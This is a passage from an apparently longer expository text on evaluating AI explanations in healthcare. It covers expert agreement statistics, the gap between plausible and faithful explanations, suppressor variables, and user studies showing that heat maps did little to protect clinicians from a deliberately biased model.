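
Later studies have found similar weaknesses in other kinds of scan, though with fewer experts. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025) asked one radiologist to judge maps of breast, lung and knee scans without knowing which network had produced them. Each scan consists of many slices. The Grad-CAM maps from a conventional network highlighted a slice containing the lesion in 37 of 150 cases and the core of the lesion in none. Attention maps from the researchers' own transformer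 network highlighted a slice containing the lesion in 136 cases and the core in 57.

One radiologist's idea of the "core" may be stricter than another's, and the researchers acknowledge that more raters and a measure such as IoU would have been better. But strictness can't fully explain the zero, because the same radiologist accepted 57 of the other maps. The cause of the improvement is less clear. The transformer was also the more accurate network, particularly on knees, so its maps may be better because it had learned to use more relevant parts of the image. Even so, only 3 of its 50 knee maps marked the core of the injury.

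In *Addressing Clinical Ambiguity in Breast Density Assessment*, Triqui and Kaid-Slimane (2026) asked two radiologists to assess Grad-CAM maps for 100 randomly drawn cases. The maps came from a model that sorts mammograms into two neighbouring categories of breast density. The radiologists judged that 54 maps fully matched the relevant tissue, 31 partly matched and 15 did not match. The paper also reports 87% exact agreement between the maps and the radiologists' consensus, which is hard to reconcile with 54 full matches. One radiologist was a co-author, and Triqui and Kaid-Slimane accept that this leaves a risk of bias.

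### Correcting agreement for chance

Experts who rate explanations can often agree by chance, so simply counting how often they give the same answer can be misleading. Suppose two raters each judge 100 explanations and each call 90 of them right. They both say "right" on 82 explanations and both say "wrong" on 2, so they agree on 84%. But two people who each said "right" at random 90% of the time would be expected to agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

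Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got beyond chance, as a share of the distance they could have covered:

kappa = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the same raters had each called half of the explanations right and still agreed on 84%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68. For ratings on a scale, researchers use a weighted kappa, which counts ratings of 5 and 6 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 6.

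Cohen's kappa compares two raters. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of them, and copes with missing ratings:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In the example, alpha is 0.12, which means that the raters disagreed 88% as often as they would have by chance.

Kappa or alpha can be low because the raters can't tell good explanations from bad ones, or because the study contained hardly any bad ones. Researchers have to look at the explanations to tell which, because neither the raw percentage agreement nor kappa is enough.

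### What rating panels report

Cheong and colleagues built a system that classifies white blood cells and explains each result using features such as size, roundness and colour. They showed 18 images to nine laboratory staff, all qualified to read blood films, and asked whether the explanations matched their own reasoning. They reported 96.9% agreement.

That figure combines "agree" with "somewhat agree". Full agreement was 78.4%. The paper gives no kappa or alpha, but its counts give an alpha of about 0.13. Nine people each rated 18 images, and of the 162 answers, 157 were positive and 5 negative, with three of the negative answers on the same image.

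The staff hardly disagreed at all, and alpha was low because there was so little for them to reject. The researchers don't explain how they selected the images, but the classifier is right 99.84% of the time, so 18 random images would probably include no mistakes. The study shows that the staff liked these explanations, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a bad one.

For the image that drew three negative answers, the staff who objected thought the cell was a different type from the one the system named. They were objecting to the classification, and the question gave them no way to judge the explanation separately.

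*Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve cardiologists about a system that looks for abnormal heartbeats, calculates SHAP values, and has a language model turn the largest ones into a short report. Eleven of them said that the report increased their trust in the prediction. The sample is too small to establish much, and the paper's 95% confidence interval for that result runs from 61.5% to 99.8%.

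The cardiologists rated five statements about whether the explanations were plausible, were clear, increased trust and gave new insights, and whether the cardiologist would be comfortable using the system. None of the statements was about whether the report was correct. The paper's two example reports both explain correct predictions, one of a premature beat and one of a normal beat. About 7% of the beats the system flags as abnormal are actually normal, and a report on one of those would have been a harder test. Khalid and colleagues call the survey formative and say it isn't clinical validation, but elsewhere in the paper they treat it as evidence that their reports resolve the "black box" problem.

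*A Feature-Augmented Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model for Diagnosing Alzheimer's Disease* (Al-bakri, Bejuri and colleagues, 2025) reports a "100% trust score" from five doctors. The score is the number of participants who trust the model divided by the total number. One doctor expressed full trust. The other four expressed conditional trust, meaning they understood the diagnosis but wanted further clarification. If only full trust counted, the score would be 20%. A table in the paper lists one of the five as "Neutral" on confidence in explainable AI.

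The doctors also confirmed that the heat maps matched their expectations, because the maps highlighted the lateral ventricles, fluid-filled spaces in the brain that widen as Alzheimer's disease progresses. But the researchers had trained the image model only on the middle slice of each scan, which they chose because it shows the ventricles clearly. This choice made a match more likely.

These panels are small partly because specialists have little time. An early survey can still help developers find confusing wording. For example, three of the five doctors in the Alzheimer's study said the written explanations could be clearer. But a percentage from such a survey is misleading when an abstract presents it as a measure of the explanations' quality.

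### When the experts disagree

Studies that include wrong predictions and compare the experts with one another tend to give less reassuring results. For *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues recruited ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. A model predicted whether a Covid-19 patient needed to stay in hospital. The researchers paired each emergency doctor with an infectious disease specialist of similar experience and gave both the same ten cases, five of which the model had predicted wrongly.

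For each case, the clinicians saw three explanations: SHAP values, a small decision tree, and a Bayesian network (a diagram of how the factors depend on one another). They rated each from 1 to 6 on how understandable it was and how much it helped them decide. No pair of clinicians reached a weighted kappa of 0.4, a common threshold for moderate agreement, on any of the three explanations.

The differences between the clinicians' ratings could be noise or real disagreement. If they are noise, the clinicians had no stable opinion and might have given different ratings the next day, so the average rating would be weak evidence about any one explanation. If they are real, the clinicians wanted different things from an explanation, and an average would hide that.

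The Pavia study found some evidence of real differences. Infectious disease specialists chose SHAP as the best method 72% of the time, compared with 44% for emergency doctors, who chose the tree almost as often. One emergency doctor said the tree resembled emergency doctors' mental flowcharts. The specialties also differed significantly in their ratings of the Bayesian network, but not in their ratings of SHAP or the tree. Bergomi and colleagues suggest that clinicians may inherently differ in how they judge explanations, but warn that five pairs are too few to generalise from.

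Every pair combined two specialties, so the design can't show whether disagreement within a pair came from the difference in specialty, personal taste or chance. Pairs from the same specialty would have helped to separate the effect of specialty from the other two. Asking each clinician to rate some cases twice would have shown how much of the disagreement was due to chance.

Experts also disagree about simpler things, such as what a highlighted area shows. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* (2022), Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues showed 36 radiologists the heat maps for 20 lung scans, five of which the AI had misclassified. Each map showed how the AI's malignancy score changed when small blocks of the scan were covered in turn. The radiologists described the highlighted areas in their own words, and they agreed on the main label, such as "nodule"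 or "vessel", for only 5 of 41 areas.

Free-text answers make disagreement more likely, even though the researchers merged words with the same meaning. But a doctor who takes the highlighted spot for a blood vessel will draw a different conclusion from the same map than one who takes it for a nodule.

For three harmless cases the AI had called malignant, most radiologists described the highlighted areas as nodules. They also used some terms associated with cancer, such as "lobulated", significantly more often than for the harmless cases the AI had classified correctly. The highlighted areas looked suspicious to the radiologists too, so the map alone would not have helped them recognise the false alarms.

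Experts agree much more when the question is narrow. The two radiologists in the breast density study had a kappa of 0.82, but they judged only whether a coloured area lay on the relevant tissue. The Pavia clinicians judged whether an explanation helped them, which depends on the person as well as the explanation. A low kappa is a serious problem when a question should have one right answer, such as where a lesion is, but on a question about usefulness it may only mean that different users need different explanations.

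The studies differ in the choices that most affect their results.

| Study | Experts | Were wrong predictions included? | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheong and colleagues | 9 | Not reported | Not reported; alpha of about 0.13 from the published counts |
| Khalid and colleagues | 12 | None among the published examples | Not reported |
| Al-bakri and colleagues | 5 | Not reported | Not reported |
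| Triqui and Kaid-Slimane | 2 | Cases drawn regardless of the prediction | Kappa of 0.82 |
| Bergomi and colleagues | 10, in pairs | Half of the cases | Weighted kappa below 0.4 for every pair |
| Gandomkar and colleagues | 36 | 5 of 20 cases | Same main label in 5 of 41 areas |

### Scoring text against criteria from experts

Rating panels are slow, and a developer who changes the system has to convene a new one. T-FIX, a benchmark for explanations written by language models, instead uses specialists in fields such as surgery and astronomy to help define the criteria that a good explanation in their field should reflect. A language model then breaks an explanation into separate claims, discards the irrelevant ones, and scores how well each remaining claim matches the criteria.

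For example, a criterion for gallbladder surgery might be that the surgeon can see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder before cutting anything. An explanation that calls a cut safe because both structures are visible would score well on that claim, while one that calls it safe because "the image is clear" would score badly. An explanation with three relevant claims that scored 1, 0.5 and 0 would average 0.5.

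This approach makes it possible to score thousands of explanations by the same standard. It also makes disagreement explicit, because specialists can argue about the wording of a criterion instead of giving different scores for unrecorded reasons. Underwriters could write criteria for explanations of loan refusals in the same way. One criterion might be that the explanation compares the applicant's debts with her income.

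But the score depends on the criteria and on the model that applies them. A sound reason that the specialists left off the list will score badly. The scoring model may also give an explanation a high score for using the right vocabulary, so researchers have to compare its scores with specialists' scores on a sample of explanations and report the kappa. And a language model trained on textbooks can state the accepted criteria even if it didn't use them to reach its answer.

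### A protocol for a sound study

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether radiologists agree with a pneumonia model's heat maps. Based on the strengths and faults of these studies, it could use the following procedure.

1. Write a question with one meaning, such as "Does the coloured area lie on the part of the lung that shows pneumonia?" Ask about the diagnosis, clarity and trust separately.
2. Recruit radiologists who had no part in developing the model. Have one group outline the pneumonia to create the ground truth, and have a second group do the same to provide a human benchmark.
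3. Draw the cases at random, then add wrong predictions until there are enough to analyse separately. With 100 correct predictions and 50 wrong ones, the hospital could compare the two.
4. Mix in some decoys, such as a heat map made from another patient's X-ray.
5. Ask a third group to rate the maps. Each rater records a diagnosis and marks the evidence before seeing the map. Shuffle the cases, and don't reveal which maps are decoys or which predictions are wrong.
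6. Show each rater some of the same cases again several weeks later, to measure how consistent that person is.
7. Publish the number of raters who chose each answer, without merging "somewhat agree" into "agree". Report IoU and hit rate beside the human benchmark, and kappa or alpha with a confidence interval. If the raters come from several specialties, give the results for each.

Shuffling correct and wrong predictions matters because their order can affect experts' ratings. Bergomi and colleagues showed clinicians all the correct predictions first, so that early mistakes would not bias them against the system. A difference between the ratings of correct and wrong predictions could therefore also come from tiredness or practice.

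The decoys make the approval rate for the real maps much easier to interpret. If the radiologists approve 90% of the real maps but only 20% of the decoys, they can clearly tell them apart. If they approve 85% of the decoys, we learn almost nothing about the maps from the 90%. A hospital that can't run the full procedure should keep the decoys and the wrong predictions, because neither requires more radiologists.

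## Deciding what expert agreement proves

Suppose the hospital follows that procedure, and its radiologists accept 90% of the real heat maps but only 20% of the decoys. The hospital has learned that the maps usually mark the part of the lung a radiologist would examine, but it still has no evidence that the model used that part.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility and should play no part in a test of faithfulness. A radiologist knows what pneumonia looks like, and an underwriter knows what makes a loan risky, but neither knows how a particular model arrived at its output. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) states more formally that the knowledge experts compare an explanation with is independent of the model. If the hospital replaced its model with a different one, the radiologists' outlines would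 stay the same. A larger panel of radiologists would only measure plausibility more precisely.

Grading written explanations against a checklist has the same problem, because a checklist covers only what the explanation states. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of such checklists for medical answers, recommends a separate experiment in which researchers change the inputs and record what happens to the answer.

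### Two explanation methods for one faulty model

An invented case shows how much expert agreement and faithfulness can differ. A model labels 100 chest X-rays. In 60 it relies on the lung, and in the other 40 on a marker that one hospital prints on its films. Radiologists compare the heat maps from two explanation methods with their own outlines.

The first method is completely faithful. The radiologists accept its 60 maps of the lung and reject its 40 maps of the marker. The second method always highlights the lung, so they accept all 100 of its maps. A hospital that used expert agreement to choose between the methods would pick the second, which hides all 40 cases in which the model relied on the marker. The second method doesn't need access to the model, since any program that can find a lung in an X-ray could draw the same maps.

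Rejection is also hard to interpret. If a radiologist rejects a map, the map may correctly show that the model relied on the wrong thing, or the model may have relied on the lung and the map may be wrong. The radiologist may also be mistaken, because models can use real patterns that nobody in the field has noticed yet. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticises the usual practice of comparing an explanation with a single human one when several may be valid.

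Most real methods fall between perfectly faithful and completely unaffected by the model. Suppose that in 90% of the X-rays, one method's map shows the area the model relied on, and in the rest it shows the other area. Another method's map does so in only 60%.

| | Method that is right in 90% of cases | Method that is right in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Maps the radiologists accept | 58 | 52 |
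| Accepted maps that hide a reliance on the marker | 4 (7%) | 16 (31%) |
| Maps the radiologists reject | 42 | 48 |
| Rejected maps where the model did rely on the marker | 36 (86%) | 24 (50%) |

The two methods have similar agreement rates, 58% and 52%, and a study of this size could easily miss the difference. But a rejected map from the better method is good evidence of a fault in the model, while one from the worse method is no better than a coin toss. The hospital can't learn which method it has by asking the radiologists, so it needs another test, such as planting a known cause.

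### Suppressor variables, or why experts reject true explanations

Experts can be right about the medicine and still reject a faithful explanation. Suppose a laboratory measures a substance whose true level is +1 in people with a disease and −1 in people without it. Electrical interference, which averages zero, distorts the measurement. A second sensor records only the interference, and the model subtracts one reading from the other:

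first reading = true level + interference

second reading = interference

score = first reading − second reading = true level

A healthy patient is tested when the interference is 3. Her readings are 2 and 3, her score is −1, and the model correctly classifies her as healthy. If the reference is each reading's average, which is zero, the Shapley values are +2 for the first reading and −3 for the second. According to this attribution, the measurement of the substance pointed towards disease, and the interference reading outweighed it.

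A doctor would probably reject that explanation because electrical interference has nothing to do with the disease, but the attribution correctly describes the calculation. If the laboratory replaced the second reading with its average of zero, the score would rise to 2 and the model would wrongly diagnose the disease.

Statisticians call an input like the second reading a suppressor variable. It carries no information about the outcome by itself, but it improves the prediction by helping the model remove irrelevant variation from another input. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic example, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may need a patient's age to tell whether her blood pressure is unusual. A specialist who knows that age doesn't affect the disease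 could easily mistake the model's use of age for a fault.

Experts can also accept a faithful explanation and draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A model that corrects for this difference will use the patient's sex, and a clinician who sees that in the explanation may wrongly infer that sex affects the risk of disease.

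Many common methods assign importance to suppressor variables. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations all give the suppressor some importance in a problem much like the laboratory example. Looking only at the highest-ranked inputs does not solve this, because a suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the informative input.

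A few methods gave it none. One of them, Pattern, measures how each input varies with the model's output across the training data. In the laboratory example, the score equals the true level, which is unrelated to the interference, so the second reading gets zero. Experts would prefer this result, but it doesn't show that the model subtracts the second reading.

Haufe and colleagues argue that methods fail when they credit suppressors, because people who read that an input is "important" tend to assume it is related to the outcome. They also criticise removal tests for rewarding methods that do this, since removing a suppressor makes the model less accurate. Their criticism is right if the explanation is meant to teach somebody about the disease, but the suppressor deserves some credit if the explanation is meant to report what drove the model's output.

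Even then, the explanation has to specify which change it describes. If the actual interference in the laboratory rises, both readings rise equally and the score stays the same. The score changes only if somebody edits the second reading alone. The laboratory example is also unusually simple. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues expect real suppressors will often carry a little information about the outcome, and they studied only a linear model.

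Suppressors matter for accountability because they can make a protected characteristic look important for very different reasons. A hiring model that gives weight to sex may be using it to predict how well a person will do the job, or to remove a difference between men and women that distorts another input, such as a test score. Employment specialists would want to know which before judging the model, but they can't tell from the attribution without also knowing how the inputs are related in the data.

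### The case against using plausibility as a criterion

Researchers often use plausibility to evaluate explanations anyway. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, describes a common strategy of showing individual, possibly hand-picked examples that look reasonable. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, by Weina Jin and two co-authors, argues that researchers should stop using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanation methods.

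Jin and colleagues compare an explanation method to a telescope. Both should show what is there, so the method should be judged against the model's decision process and not against what people expected to see. Comparing its explanations with human ones also confuses the quality of the method with the quality of the model. In the X-ray case, if the developers retrained the model so that it relied on the marker in only 10 images, agreement with the faithful method would rise from 60% to 90% although the method had not changed.

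An implausible explanation can be more informative than a plausible one. In one example, a model labels a photograph "bee", and the heat map marks a flower. If a caption confirms that the model relied on the flower, a user can see what went wrong. A developer who chose explanation methods for their plausibility would lose that warning.

Their main objection concerns misleading explanations, meaning plausible explanations of wrong decisions. People normally expect a convincing explanation to accompany a true conclusion, but most explanation methods do nothing to ensure this. *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) discusses the resulting "white box paradox", in which persuasive explanations of incorrect advice can lead people to trust it.

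Jin and colleagues also prove that explanations of this kind limit how accurate a person and a model can be together. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a doctor is right 80% of the time. If the explanations are equally plausible for right and wrong diagnoses, the doctor will accept both equally often. If she accepts 70% of the model's diagnoses and decides the other cases herself, the two will be right in 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 80% = 87% of cases. Accepting more would raise the figure, but never above 90%. To beat the model, she has to reject its wrong diagnoses more often than its right ones. Jin and colleagues assume that she either accepts the diagnosis or ignores it, but real doctors may combine it with their own judgement.

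In one experiment, 35 neurosurgeons graded tumours from brain scans, first alone and then with a model's prediction and a heat map. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the map matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 decisions in which the surgeon's final answer agreed with the model, and 3.82 for the 95 in which it didn't.

After adjusting for how difficult each scan was, Jin and colleagues conclude that plausible maps made the surgeons more likely to agree with the model. But the influence could also run the other way, because a surgeon who had already reached the same diagnosis would probably find a map that supported it more convincing. The researchers acknowledge that they could not separate surgeons who accepted the model's advice from those who had reached the same answer independently.

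In a second analysis, they compared 16 explanation methods on the tumour-grading task, measuring plausibility by how much of the highlighted area lay inside the tumour outline. The methods with the most plausible maps also produced the most misleading explanations, with a high rank correlation. This is partly to be expected, because a method that makes all its maps more plausible will also make the maps for wrong predictions more plausible. The warning to developers still applies, because they get the misleading maps along with the others. The methods also differed in faithfulness, and the researchers say they don't know whether the result would hold if all the methods were highly faithful. The five more faithful methods showed the same tendency, but five are too few for a statistical test.

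Plausibility was also a poor guide to whether the model was right. For the same 16 methods, it correlated with the quality of the model's decision at only about 0.3 to 0.4. A method's plausibility also didn't carry over reliably to a new task. When the researchers compared twelve methods on brain and knee scans, the methods' average scores on the two tasks were moderately correlated. A hospital therefore can't assume that orthopaedic surgeons will find a method plausible because neurosurgeons did.

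Jin and colleagues would keep plausibility as a means to an end. In their view, a good method would give plausible explanations when the model is right and implausible ones when it is wrong, so that users could tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. They also suggest telling users how often misleading explanations occur, and showing the explanation for the model's second choice beside the explanation for its first.

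### Studies that measure both properties

Expert agreement could still be a rough indicator of faithfulness if plausible explanations were usually faithful. Few studies measure both properties on the same explanations, and some of those use a language model instead of experts.

*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) measured the faithfulness of several language models' self-explanations by intervening on the models' internal activity. GPT-4o scored the explanations' plausibility, using human explanations as a reference. Faithfulness and plausibility were positively correlated, more strongly on a common-sense test than on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers urge caution because the sample was small. *LExT* (2025) found a similar pattern on medical questions, where Llama and Gemma did well on both faithfulness and plausibility, while Phi 3.5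 and Meditron did badly on both.

These comparisons are between models, and a more capable model may be better at both. But a doctor who uses one model needs to know whether the explanations she finds convincing are more likely to be faithful than the ones she doesn't. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they are. It tested language models on clinical questions and found that explanations of correct answers were often less faithful than explanations of incorrect ones. If doctors tend to approve of reasoning that leads to the right answer, their approval could sometimes favour the less faithful explanation.

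Evidence that experts consider sufficient is not always sufficient for a model. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025), specialists marked the passages in medical reports that indicated where a cancer had started. The researchers then tested whether a model could make the same prediction from the marked passages alone, and some passages led the model to a wrong prediction.

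Any correlation with expert ratings also depends on how reliable the ratings are. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) combined tests of faithfulness with ratings from five clinicians, who assessed 30 answers from each of three language models. The reliability of the panel's average rating was 0.49, so only about half of the variation in the averages reflected real differences between the answers. Even if the quality the clinicians were trying to rate matched faithfulness perfectly, and researchers measured faithfulness without error, the correlation would be about 0.7, the square root of 0.49. The clinicians also gave the three models almost identical average scores for logical consistency, from 4.02 to 4.10, while their average scores for medical accuracy varied more, from 3.49 to 4.03.

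Researchers can learn more by reporting the two properties separately for each explanation. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025), a study of the codes hospitals assign to diagnoses, measures faithfulness by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and plausibility by overlap with human annotations. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), a study of laypeople and domain experts, scores faithfulness as the share of slightly altered inputs on which the explanation and the model give similar outputs. Similar outputs on 80 of 100 altered inputs would give a score of 0.8. Correlating such scores with experts' ratings of the same explanations would answer the doctor's question directly.

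### What experts can still contribute

Expert review is still useful. A faithfulness test can show that a model relied on a hospital marker, but it takes someone who knows medicine to establish that the marker is a bad reason to diagnose pneumonia. In the invented case, once the hospital knows that the first method is faithful, it can find all 40 faults from the 40 maps its radiologists reject. Likewise, an underwriter or a lawyer can supply the standard for judging a faithful explanation of a loan refusal.

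Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend a larger role for explanations. They accept that explanations can be unfaithful and that users can be biased, but reply that every technology can fail. Researchers often misuse p-values, for example, and nobody takes that as a sufficient reason to abandon significance tests. They want clinicians to check the reasons behind individual predictions and report suspicious ones, so that the hospital can find faults in the whole system. They also want developers to discard clinically implausible models before starting a trial, because trials are slow and expensive.

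They concede that this works less well for images, because a highlighted area doesn't show what the model recognised there. With health records, by contrast, if an explanation names a patient's glucose level, the doctor knows what that is and can consider whether it makes sense as a reason. She may also notice that the model treated a test result she finds worrying as harmless.

Their proposal works well if somebody has first tested the explanations for faithfulness. Otherwise developers could discard a good model because of an unfaithful explanation. Even a faithful explanation may look implausible because of a suppressor variable, so a clinician's objection should lead to an investigation before anyone rejects the model. Clinicians can still check the model's inputs without a faithfulness test. For example, if the explanation lists the glucose value that the model received, they can compare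 it with the laboratory's result.

Some researchers would accept less detail about the model if it made explanations easier for people to use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, keeps plausibility as a goal because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation must be plausible before anyone can understand it. It also reports the view that an approximate explanation may give a particular user "sufficient understanding" for a particular task.

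In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) go further and propose a separate kind of system they call Explanatory AI. It answers "Why does this make sense?" instead of describing how the model reached its output. They base the design on existing theories of explanation and on interviews with six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. The medical reasoning may well help a nurse who has to act on a changed dose more than a list of SHAP values would. The researchers insist that these explanations remain truthful and medically valid, and they expect auditors to go on using technical methods.

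That division of labour works less well when someone wants to challenge a decision. In one of their examples, a loan officer uses a technical report to satisfy the regulator and a narrative to explain the decision to the applicant. If the narrative only shows why a refusal would make sense, the applicant may never learn the actual reason, although she is most likely to spot a mistake in it. A narrative can reasonably leave out minor factors for clarity, but it should not replace the main factor with a more sensible one.

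An explanation can also be useful without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the answers with better-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the explanations would show nothing about how the system reached its answers.

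What people can conclude from expert review therefore depends on whether somebody has tested the explanations first.

| Result of the review | No prior faithfulness test | Explanations have passed a suitable faithfulness test |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree with the explanation | It is plausible. The model may have used something else entirely. | The model probably used evidence that experts accept. It may have used that evidence badly, and the decision may still be wrong. |
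| Experts disagree with the explanation | The model, the explanation method or the experts may be at fault. Test the method before changing the model. | Investigate the model. It may rely on a wrong cue, a suppressor variable or a real pattern that the experts don't know. |
| Experts disagree with one another | The question may be unclear or have several good answers. | The model probably used the stated factor, but the experts have not settled whether it is an acceptable reason. |

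## Testing what the explanation does to the people who use it

Doctors may make the same diagnoses with heat maps as without them, even when the heat maps are faithful to the model and radiologists endorse them. To learn whether explanations change what people do, researchers have to run an experiment with the people who will use them, and many never do. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) shortlisted 274 papers on health applications and found that 84 had no evaluation with users.

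### What user studies measure

User studies measure whether people like the explanation, whether they can predict the model's output, when they follow its advice, and how good their final decisions are.

Satisfaction is the easiest effect to measure. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German heart clinicians about three explanations of a single prediction, using a standard questionnaire, the explanation satisfaction scale. Most preferred SHAP because they found its charts intuitive. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, clinicians rated whether explanations had increased their trust on a five-point scale where zero was neutral. The average rating was 0.54 for feature attributions, 0.37 for counterfactual explanations and 0.30 for rules.

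Such answers have the same limits as the expert ratings discussed earlier, and may not predict behaviour. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a "perception-behavior gap", in which clinicians say they are sceptical of AI advice but follow it. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, a survey of 342 AI users in South Korea, states that its self-reports cannot show whether people relied on AI when they should have.

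Forward simulation tests whether people can predict a model's output. In the version that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, a person sees the input and the explanation but not the model, and guesses what the model decided. *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI* (Celar, 2023) reports four experiments with 731 people. Participants saw the information an AI system had received, its decisions and an explanation of each one. The system dealt with either drinking and driving, a topic familiar to most people, or chemical safety, an unfamiliar one. In the first two experiments, participants then tried to predict the system's decisions, and in the last two they made their own decisions.

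An explanation can reveal the decision it explains. Anyone who reads "too many recent inquiries" will guess that the lender refused the application, so a tester should ask people to predict decisions on new cases that come without explanations. Even then, accurate predictions don't prove that the explanations were true. If the lender's letters list debt as the reason but the model uses postcodes, readers will still predict many decisions correctly, as long as people in the penalised postcodes also have more debt.

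Reliance is the share of the model's advice that people follow. Researchers need to count it separately for correct and incorrect advice, because appropriate reliance means that people follow the correct advice and override the rest. Decision quality is the share of final decisions that are correct, and it depends on the model and the person as well as the explanation.

### Choosing what to compare with

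To measure the effect of an explanation, a study should compare people who get a recommendation with an explanation to people who get the same recommendation without one. Comparing them with people who get no recommendation mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the recommendation.

An explanation can seem much more helpful when it is compared with no help than when it is compared with the prediction alone. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers what appears to be the same tumour-grading experiment that Jin and colleagues analysed. The 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The prediction and heat map together raised accuracy by 6 percentage points, but the heat map added only 0.8 of those, which was not statistically significant.

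A study also needs to include cases in which the AI's advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it used only cases in which the advice was correct. In those cases, anything that makes people follow the advice more often will improve accuracy. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, has a better design. Separate groups received different types of explanation or none, and every participant saw both correct and incorrect advice, at both high and low certainty.

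Researchers can also replace real explanations with faulty ones as a placebo. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in 10 cases without telling the clinicians, by shuffling the factors and their contributions in the explanations of insulin doses. If clinicians decide just as well with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the content of the explanations isn't helping them.

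### More trust without better judgement

Suppose caseworkers use a model's advice to decide 100 benefit claims, which researchers have chosen so that the advice is right on 50 and wrong on 50. Each claim is either granted or refused, so a caseworker who rejects wrong advice always makes the right decision.

| | Advice alone | Advice with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
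| Wrong advice followed | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Correct final decisions | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

The explanation makes the caseworkers follow 70 recommendations instead of 50, and they would probably report more trust in the system. But it increases their reliance on right and wrong advice equally, so the 10 correct decisions they gain are cancelled out by the 10 they lose.

If the model were right on 80 of the 100 claims and the caseworkers followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, the explanation would raise their correct decisions from 60 to 72. They would be no better at spotting mistakes, and would follow 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations instead of 8. If they were ordered to follow the model every time, they would make 80 correct decisions. An explanation can therefore raise accuracy just by making caseworkers follow the model more often, which makes a wrong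 decision more likely for claimants whose cases the model got wrong.

### Heat maps that revealed a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

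Each clinician assessed two patients unaided, then six with a model's ratings. For three of those six, the ratings came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three, from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians also saw heat maps and 231 saw only the ratings. Unaided, the clinicians were correct about 73% of the time.

| Change in accuracy from unaided diagnosis | Rating only | Rating and heat map |
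|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the accurate model, the heat map added 1.5 points to the effect of the rating. With a biased model, clinicians who saw the heat maps did almost as badly as those who didn't, and HealthDay (2023) reported that the difference was not significant. The maps should have been most useful in this case, because they showed the fault. For example, one such model rated pneumonia as likely if the patient was 80 or older, and its heat maps highlighted low bone density, which is a sign of age, not lung infection.

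These explanations were faithful but implausible, a combination that ought to put an expert on guard. Jabbour's diagnosis, quoted in Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, is that a clinician has to understand what the explanation means. A doctor who sees coloured ribs may assume that the map is imprecise, which would often be reasonable given Grad-CAM's coarse grid. An auditor who saw a hundred of these maps together would be much more likely to notice the pattern than a clinician who saw three.

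The experiment used written cases, so it can't show how clinicians would behave after months with the same system. But it is strong evidence against relying on clinicians to catch a biased model just because they can see its explanations.

### Trials and meta-analyses since then

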